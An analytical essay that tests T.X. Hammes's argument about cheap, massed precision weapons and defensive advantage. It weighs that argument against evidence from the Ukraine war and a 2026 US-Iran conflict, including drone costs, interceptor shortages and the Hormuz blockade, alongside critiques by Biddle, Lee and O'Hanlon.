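Lee had already offered a different explanation for Russia's early losses. By September 2022, the open-source researchers at Oryx had documented the loss of 994 Russian tanks, of which at least 340 had been abandoned. He thought the true share might be as high as half, because Ukrainian soldiers destroyed many tanks that Russian crews had already left. Most Russian soldiers had learned of the invasion only hours before it began, and tank units ran short of fuel and spare parts and lacked infantry. Russia had cut some of its infantry battalions from 460 soldiers to 345, and many went to war at two-thirds to three-quarters of full strength.

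Lee adds that artillery and old Soviet mines destroyed many of the tanks that crews didn't abandon. Guided missiles got more attention partly because soldiers filmed the hits. Artillery battalions are expensive, so he saw little evidence here of a shift towards small, cheap defensive weapons.

Hammes replied that more infantry would not have solved the problem, because soldiers on foot can no longer keep missile teams out of range. An NLAW anti-tank missile reaches 800 metres, so he calculated that a circular screen around the tanks would be about 5,000 metres long (2π × 800). A Javelin reaches 4,000 metres, which makes the screen about 25,000 metres long. A company of 100 soldiers would have to stand 250 metres apart to cover it.

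The geometry is right, but it assumes the tanks are alone in open country. Attackers with friendly troops on both sides need to cover only the front, perhaps a quarter of the circle, and hills, woods and buildings often block a four-kilometre shot. Drones and artillery can also attack missile teams without anyone walking the perimeter. The example shows that an infantry screen is no longer enough, but Hammes needs more than that to answer Lee, who also blamed poor planning, supply and leadership.

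Lee expected NATO armies to avoid Russia's mistakes, but a later exercise, Hedgehog in 2025, gives some reason for doubt. According to the OSU Slavic Center's *Cheap Weapons, Expensive Consequences*, ten Ukrainian drone operators "neutralized" two NATO battalions in less than a day. The exercise involved no live fire, but the battalions were neither demoralised nor out of fuel.

### Biddle's case for continuity

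Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes the broader objection that results in battle depend mainly on how armies use their forces, and that new weapons have changed those results only gradually. He summarised his *Foreign Affairs* essay "Back in the Trenches" in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023).

Biddle compares tank losses in Ukraine with those in earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. In 1943 alone, Germany lost 113 per cent of the tanks it had at the start of the year, which was possible because factories kept replacing them. Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Few people concluded from those earlier losses that the tank was obsolete. Biddle also estimates that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused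 about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He sees a steady rise of about 0.05 a year, and argues that it has been gradual because soldiers adapt to deadlier weapons by spreading out, digging in and hiding.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Three wars are too few to show a steady trend, since most of the rise came between 1945 and 2022 and could have been gradual or sudden. The tank figures leave out how much ground the attacker gained. At Amiens the British advanced up to eight miles on the first day. By Bolton and Nagl's figures, Russia lost more than 5,000 tanks and infantry vehicles in 2024 and took roughly 4,100 square kilometres, or more than one vehicle lost for each square kilometre. By Hammes's definition, the ground gained relative to vehicles lost matters more than the loss rate.

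Biddle is more persuasive about breakthroughs. In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, he explains that attackers have rarely broken through deep, well-prepared defences in the past century. They succeed when defences are shallow or badly prepared, or when the defenders are poorly supplied or unwilling to fight. The Russians had these weaknesses around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022, but no longer had them by the late spring of 2023.

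### What stopped the attacks

Ukraine's rapid advance near Kharkiv in September 2022 fits Biddle's account well. Russia had few troops there, and Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres within weeks. Biddle has compared the advance with Germany's conquest of France in 1940. War on the Rocks objects that the two campaigns differed too much in scale and methods, and that he underrates how much surveillance and modern missiles have hindered manoeuvre. The objection is reasonable, but Kharkiv still shows that an army could break through despite drones and satellites.

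Ukraine attacked again in the summer of 2023 but failed against deep Russian defences. Bolton and Nagl blame those defences, along with inexperienced brigades, command problems, and too little mine clearing and air support. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave more weight to technology, including jamming, loitering munitions and Russian drones that directed artillery. Drones clearly helped the defenders, but an army without enough mine-clearing equipment or air cover would also have struggled against deep defences in the Second World War.

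The Kursk offensive of August 2024 is harder to reconcile with Hammes's argument. Ukrainian forces surprised the Russians by crossing the border, even though both sides had drones and satellites watching the front. They did it partly with the new tools, using jamming, cyberattacks and massed drones to mislead Russian forces and attack their weak points. Ukraine later lost most of the ground it took. Kursk is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that surveillance makes surprise impossible than against the idea that attackers suffer heavy losses for what they take.

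Drones matter much more in the later evidence. According to Bolton and Nagl, they cause more than 60 per cent of "frontline systems casualties", which seems to mean damaged and destroyed equipment, not people. By 2025, soldiers and analysts commonly said that drones could hit almost any vehicle within 10 to 20 kilometres of the front line. Russian infantry adapted by creeping forward in groups of two or three. The drones' share of these losses is high partly because Ukraine was short of artillery shells and used drones instead.

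Russia kept advancing in 2024, but slowly, taking 4,100 square kilometres, or about 0.7 per cent of Ukraine. Bolton and Nagl put Russian casualties at more than 430,000, which matches Ukraine's count for that year alone and comes to about 105 for each square kilometre. Ukraine, as Russia's enemy, may have overcounted, but even half as many casualties would be extraordinary for so little land. A full test of Hammes's definition would also need Ukraine's losses, which Kyiv doesn't publish in full.

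Ukraine's shortage of infantry helps distinguish Hammes's explanation from Biddle's. If depth and troops were all that mattered, a line with so few soldiers should have broken. By the summer of 2026 Russia had pushed the line back but had not broken through and exploited the gap on a large scale. This favours Hammes's explanation, because drones have been doing work that infantry used to do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ukraine also has minefields and fortifications, and Russia may be bad at large attacks.

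Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution accepts that drones have transformed close combat in Ukraine but doubts that the change will carry over to other wars. Laird (2026) reports in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* that O'Hanlon thinks the change depends on a front that has barely moved for years. Defenders can mass drones along all of its roughly 600 miles, but they couldn't do so on every possible route in a faster war. He expects similar fighting in Korea but not necessarily in the Baltic states.

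The timing supports O'Hanlon, because the front had largely settled by the winter of 2022–23, before either side had small attack drones in very large numbers. Trenches, mines and artillery fixed it in place, and drones then made it much harder to move. Hammes's 2021 plan for NATO is a partial answer. He proposed thick belts of mines, short-range drones and missiles along the eastern border, which the allies could prepare faster than Russia could mobilise. That might create a static front from the start, if governments paid for the belts and put them in the right places.

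### From "may" to "dominant" and back

Hammes's 2021 article won public praise before most of this evidence appeared. The *Washington Post* columnist Max Boot called it prescient in *Russia learns the perils of aggression in an age of defensive dominance*, written soon after Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022. Hammes told Boot that believers in the offence would point to "incredible Russian ineptitude", but said the war showed the potential of cheap, massed precision. He also acknowledged that Ukraine had begun the war with few loitering munitions. The weapons whose effect he was praised for predicting had barely arrived, and Lee could largely explain the campaign's outcome by bad planning.

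General James Rainey, the head of US Army Futures Command, later expressed a similar view. In May 2024 he told reporters that technology was "dramatically increasing the strength of the defense", according to Defense One's *Defense now dramatically outweighs offense, thanks to new tech*. He suggested that tanks and infantry might have to manoeuvre mainly to get artillery and rockets into position, which would reverse the Army's usual approach. He was not announcing new doctrine, and he added, "You can't win on defense." An army that wants its territory back still has to attack at some point, as Ukraine did in 2023.

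The strength of Hammes's claim varied between 2016, when he wrote "may", and 2025, when his statements conflicted. In his 2021 title, the tactical defence "becomes dominant again", but in the 2023 brief he wrote that defenders would gain an advantage, "perhaps even dominance". In his 2024 chapter for *Beyond Ukraine*, he claimed only "major advantages" for them on land, at sea and in the air.

The more cautious versions of the argument fit Ukraine better. War on the Rocks suggests treating attack and defence as a continuum on which either one dominates only at the ends, and Ukraine since 2023 lies well towards the defender's end. But Russia has still taken ground by accepting losses, and Ukraine surprised Russia at Kursk.

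## What small states gain and the United States loses

The United States seldom fights near its own borders. It sends forces across an ocean to other governments' ports and airfields and supplies them from there. Hammes thinks cheap weapons directly threaten this kind of power projection, whatever their effect on armies at the front.

### Four effects on American strategy

In the Cato paper of 2016, Hammes lists four effects on the United States:

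- **Loss of immunity to attack.** Other states, and perhaps armed groups, gain long-range precise weapons that can reach American bases and even American ports. A few mines in US harbours would push up shipping insurance and therefore import prices. Hammes asks whether voters would support a distant war on those terms.
- **Tactically dominant defence.** Hammes describes the missions of US forces as "inherently offensive", so he wants the Pentagon to run experiments on how they could still carry them out.
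- **The return of mass.** Since the 1980s the United States has relied on precise weapons to beat larger armies, and this worked twice against Iraq. It works less well when the enemy's weapons are both numerous and precise.
- **The return of mobilisation.** In the Second World War, civilian factories switched quickly to making weapons. By 1990 weapons had become too complex for that, but Hammes expected 3D printing to make the switch possible again if the Pentagon planned for it in peacetime.

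The last effect fits badly with the claim that power is diffusing. If wars again depend on how much industry a country can convert to military production, large industrial states gain the most, especially China, which has more factories than any other country.

### The Kuwait airport

Hammes's best illustration of lost immunity is a threat against Kuwait that involves no attack on Americans. In 2016, much of the American support for Iraq's war against Islamic State flowed through Kuwait. Hammes imagines the group proving that it can hit an airliner parked at Kuwait's international airport, then promising not to if Kuwait withdraws landing rights from the countries that support the Iraqi government.

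The group threatens the host country, which may have less at stake in the war than the United States does. Protecting every airport and refinery would cost Kuwait far more than the drones cost the group, so asking the Americans to leave would be the cheapest response. For the threat to work, Kuwait would have to believe that the group would keep its promise, and it would have to fear drones more than losing American protection. The second condition is doubtful, because an American-led coalition freed Kuwait from Iraqi occupation in 1991.

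Hammes also gives reasons to doubt that armed groups would adopt new technology quickly. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he recalls working with ten insurgent groups in the 1980s, all of which refused cutting-edge equipment because they didn't trust their lives to it. Islamic State began attacking with drones only in 2016, once hobby drones were common. He adds that American failures against such groups have come from bad strategy rather than bad tactics, so better drones would aggravate an existing problem.

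### What Hammes advises weaker states to buy

Hammes recommends sea denial for countries with a coast, which means stopping an enemy from using the sea without trying to control it. He points out that mines are the only weapon to have denied the US Navy freedom of the seas since 1945. Mines delayed an American landing at Wonsan, Korea, in 1950, and in 1991 the Navy lost command of the northern Gulf because of more than 1,300 Iraqi mines.

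Hammes suggests that underwater drones could do similar work and partly replace submarines. He calculates that a country could buy 17,500 of them, at $100,000 each, for the price of one American Virginia-class submarine. That implies a price of $1.75 billion per submarine, but the Navy was then paying roughly $2.7 billion, which would buy about 27,000 drones.

But the $100,000 buys a research glider without a weapon. Gliders also travel more slowly than a person walks, and the Rutgers University glider that Hammes cites for its range took over seven months to cross the Atlantic. A glider can't chase a warship, follow another submarine or fire cruise missiles at targets inland. Thousands of armed gliders might close a strait that ships have to use, which may be all a small country needs. Hammes is also right that gliders take much less skill to build and run than nuclear submarines.

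His 2019 Atlantic Council paper *The Melians' Revenge* applies similar thinking to small European states near Russia. The title refers to the people of Melos, an island Athens conquered in 416 BC after telling them, in Thucydides's account, that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. To address the same problem, Hammes later proposed defensive belts on NATO's eastern border, arguing that the alliance lacks the money, will and infrastructure to keep enough armoured units there. But the Baltic states have very little territory to fall back on, so a belt that wears down an invader over fifty kilometres could still leave Russian troops in several Estonian towns.

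The Asian version is more ambitious. In *An Affordable Defense of Asia* (2020), Hammes proposes a barrier along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. China has spent decades on anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), using missiles and other weapons to keep American forces away from its coast. Hammes would turn the same method on China:

1. Ground forces on the islands, with missiles, drones and smart mines, would stop Chinese ships from passing through the straits. Crewless boats and submarines would support them.
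2. Large warships, aircraft and armed merchant ships would stay outside the chain and control the open ocean.
3. A separate force would protect the United States itself from cruise missiles and mines.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would help build the weapons. The aim is to cut off China's seaborne trade until it gives up. The strategy would not try to overthrow China's government, and Hammes hopes this limit would lower the risk of nuclear war.

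Hammes estimates that a blockade would shrink China's economy by more than 20 per cent, because trade equals 38 per cent of the economy and 64 per cent of that trade crosses the South China Sea. Multiplying the two gives 24 per cent, but the method is wrong because the trade figure includes imports, which aren't part of a country's output. His conclusion that China would suffer more than the United States doesn't depend on this calculation, because he also cites a RAND study that estimated a fall of 25 to 35 per cent for China in the first year of a war and 5 to 10 per cent for the United States.

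### Defence in battle and attack from a distance

Hammes says that cheap weapons favour the defender, yet he expects much of their use to be in attacks on airfields and ports hundreds of miles away. He reconciles these views by limiting his claim about defence to tactics. In 2021 he exempted "strike missions" from the rule that attackers have to move and expose themselves. A country can bombard a distant air base without sending anyone there, but it can't occupy the base that way. The same weapons can therefore make a country harder to conquer while making it easier to punish from a distance.

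This distinction explains why an American expedition would be vulnerable both through its troops, who have to move, and through the bases that support them, which stay in known places.

Hammes's argument is weaker on preventing war, because strong defences discourage invasions better than they discourage surprise strikes. If both sides can destroy each other's air bases, each has a reason to fire first. Hammes opens his paper on Asia with a RAND passage that makes this point about the United States and China, which both have "an incentive to strike enemy forces before being struck by them". Hidden launchers on trucks reduce the danger because an enemy can't be sure of destroying them, but fixed targets such as runways and harbours do not.

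A more accurate version of Hammes's claim might be that cheap weapons favour forces that can hide over forces that have to move in the open or operate from known locations. Defenders in battle can usually hide, but a defending country's air force usually operates from known bases.

### The Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy left when it sank the *Moskva* with shore-based missiles in April 2022. It then attacked Russian ships with explosive drone boats and hit their base at Sevastopol with missiles. By late 2023 Russia had moved many of its main warships east to Novorossiysk, and merchant ships were again carrying Ukrainian grain along the western coast of the Black Sea without Russia's permission.

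*The Changing Character of Warfare*, a set of Hammes's slides from the National Defense University, prices one Ukrainian drone boat, the Magura V, at $273,000, so that 3,600 of them cost as much as one American Constellation-class frigate. Ukraine's campaign at sea is the best evidence for his advice on sea denial, since a country without a fleet pushed back one of the world's larger navies.

Ukraine also had help that another small state might lack. Turkey closed its straits to warships at the start of the war, so Russia couldn't bring in replacement ships. Britain and France supplied expensive missiles that Ukraine used to hit Sevastopol. Even with this help, Ukraine didn't gain control of the sea, and Russia continued to fire cruise missiles from its remaining ships.

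### The strike on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks near the bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Kyiv said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps ten of those destroyed. Even the lower estimate is a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds most of the bomber types that were hit.

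In 2016 Hammes wrote that an enemy need not fight modern aircraft in the air when it could send drones after each one "at its home station". Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases closely matched his forecast, though it took a year and a half to prepare and would be hard to repeat against an alert enemy. The raid also shows why the tactical label matters, because Ukraine was defending itself in the war as a whole but was the attacker at the air bases, where it had the advantage of surprise. The strike weakened Russia's bomber force, but Russia continued to bombard Ukrainian cities.

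### The war with Iran

The first large test against the United States itself began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts over 13,000 American strikes in the 39 days before the ceasefire of 8 April in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route out of the Persian Gulf for much of the world's oil.

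Iran's attacks resemble what Hammes described. Scanlon reports in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026) that Iran hit radars, satellite links and important aircraft at American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Zakaria writes in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* that drones made up about 71 per cent of recorded strikes on the Gulf states in the first week, and that the Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days.

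Emirati officials reported stopping more than nine in ten of the drones in the opening days. Even if a country stops 95 per cent of 1,422 drones, about 70 still get through. Outside estimates put an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a new Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. Firing one Patriot at every drone would have cost the Emirates $5.7 billion, while the drones would have cost roughly $50 million at $35,000 each. In practice, defenders used fighters, guns and cheaper missiles against many of them, so the actual costs were less lopsided. An expensive interceptor can also be worth its price if it saves a refinery or a billion-dollar radar.

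Supply became a bigger problem than price. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) cites a RUSI count of more than 11,000 munitions that the United States and its allies used in the first 16 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated that rebuilding stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, would take at least three years. After fighting resumed in July, Iran attacked at least nine American outposts, and an official told Turse that US forces were letting some missiles through when they judged that no American lives were at risk. An interception rate for that period would therefore reflect both failed interceptions and deliberate decisions not to intercept. The shortage spread well beyond the Gulf. Al-Monitor's *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) describes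 Ukraine urgently seeking interceptors while some European countries kept theirs.

The host governments didn't behave as Hammes's Kuwait scenario suggests. In January 2026, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates showed the caution he expected, saying they wouldn't let anyone use their territory or airspace to attack Iran. But after Iran struck them, both countries attacked Iran, as did Bahrain and Kuwait. This may be because Islamic State, in the scenario, offers safety in exchange for compliance, while a government already under fire has less to gain from giving in. In October, Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, attacked Saudi airports. That looks more like the scenario, but Saudi Arabia had already joined the war by then.

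Hammes was more accurate about voters. Fuel prices and inflation rose sharply, and many observers partly blamed the war for the Republicans' heavy defeat in the November elections. Iran achieved this by closing a strait near its own coast, without mining any American ports.

### Hormuz since the ceasefire

The strait has stayed at the centre of the conflict. An interim deal took effect in June, and The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) describes tankers sailing again as the United States lifted its own blockade of Iran. A week later, oil was back at its pre-war price, according to *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds* (Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. A second pause in August brought no lasting agreement, and Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is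 still shut* (2026) reported that the strait was still shut late that month.

By then each side had a blockade to bargain with. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) describes talks in September in which neither government wanted to give up its leverage first, while the American blockade was badly hurting Iran's economy. On 25 November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said two tankers had hit mines on an unauthorised route, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines*. President Trump had just claimed that more oil was passing through the strait than before the war.

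Hammes had underestimated this danger. In 2016 he wrote that such weapons "cannot stop trade" and would mainly raise insurance rates. In 2021 he came closer to recognizing it, naming Hormuz as a strait whose control could decide what resources reach an opponent.

The American blockade fits Hammes's argument too, since he thinks large warships keep their value in the open ocean. It also shows that the United States can still do great harm from a distance. Iran is hardly a small state, with about 90 million people and a missile programme dating from the 1980s, yet it couldn't protect its leaders or its airspace. Hammes's claim that defence now has the advantage in the air looks wrong for this war. He could fairly reply that Israel had already badly damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and 2025, but most small states have weaker defences than Iran had before those attacks.

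### Large states can buy in bulk too

Hammes's claim that power is moving to small states looks weaker because large states can use cheap drones too. Russia bought the Shahed's design from Iran and built its own factory. In one night in September 2025, it launched about 800 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine. Hammes's slides include a Chinese attack drone that costs about $100,000 and flies 1,100 nautical miles. China could use thousands of these to wear down the island barrier he proposes before sending any ships. The drones wouldn't carry an army across the Taiwan Strait, so his point about conquest still holds.

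The United States has been slower. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had only hundreds of them by the deadline. President Trump ordered more support for American drone makers in June 2025. A month later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones like ammunition and let lower-level commanders buy them. A billion-dollar programme followed, with a target of hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027. Ukraine makes 200,000 in little more than a week, according to Zelensky's figures. The US budget request for 2027 included more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous systems.

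In one faster programme, the American military copied the Shahed drone, at about $35,000 each, and used the copies against Iran on the first day of the war. The copies helped it attack cheaply but did not increase its supply of interceptors, which was still short in the summer.

Cheap interceptors could change this. *Iran war's new defence lesson*, by Stephen N R, describes a race among firms, including American and Indian ones, to build interceptor drones for about $5,000 each. At that price a defender could use up to seven against one $35,000 Shahed without spending more than the attacker. The interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles, but they would let crews save their Patriots for that job. The scholar David Roberts recommends this kind of layered defence to the Gulf states in *Why the Gulf States Need More Fences than F-35s* (2026), a War on the Rocks interview with Kerry Anderson.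 If it works, rich countries with a lot to protect will also benefit from weapons that are small, smart and many, and Iran will lose much of the price advantage it had in the spring.

### Fewer wars or cheaper alliances

Advocates of restraint, who want the United States to use force less often, saw early on that Hammes's argument could support their case. Christopher Preble, who ran foreign policy studies at the Cato Institute in 2016, moderated its event on the paper. He wrote in a commentary beforehand that the costs of military intervention were rising and the gains shrinking. He suggested that Americans might think harder about which wars to fight if opponents could make American actions more expensive and even retaliate inside the United States.

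Hammes's paper supports that reading. He ends it by asking whether an intervention is worthwhile "when the enemy can strike back in and out of theater". But he left the choice of grand strategy open rather than committing to restraint. By 2021 he was arguing that the same technology could let the United States defend its allies for less money if it bought fewer F-35s and carriers and more missiles, mines and drones.

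Under both positions, wars like the one with Iran would count as expensive. The positions differ on commitments such as Taiwan, where a cheaper defence makes it easier for Washington to keep promises that many advocates of restraint would prefer it to drop.

Hammes's plan for Asia also faces the problem he described in the case of Kuwait. It depends on Japan and the Philippines accepting weapons that China would try to destroy, and China could offer to spare both countries if they refused. Building the weapons jointly may help, because a country with its own missiles has more say in how it uses them and can better respond to a threat. But both governments would still have to decide whether to accept the weapons, under far greater pressure than Islamic State could have put on Kuwait.
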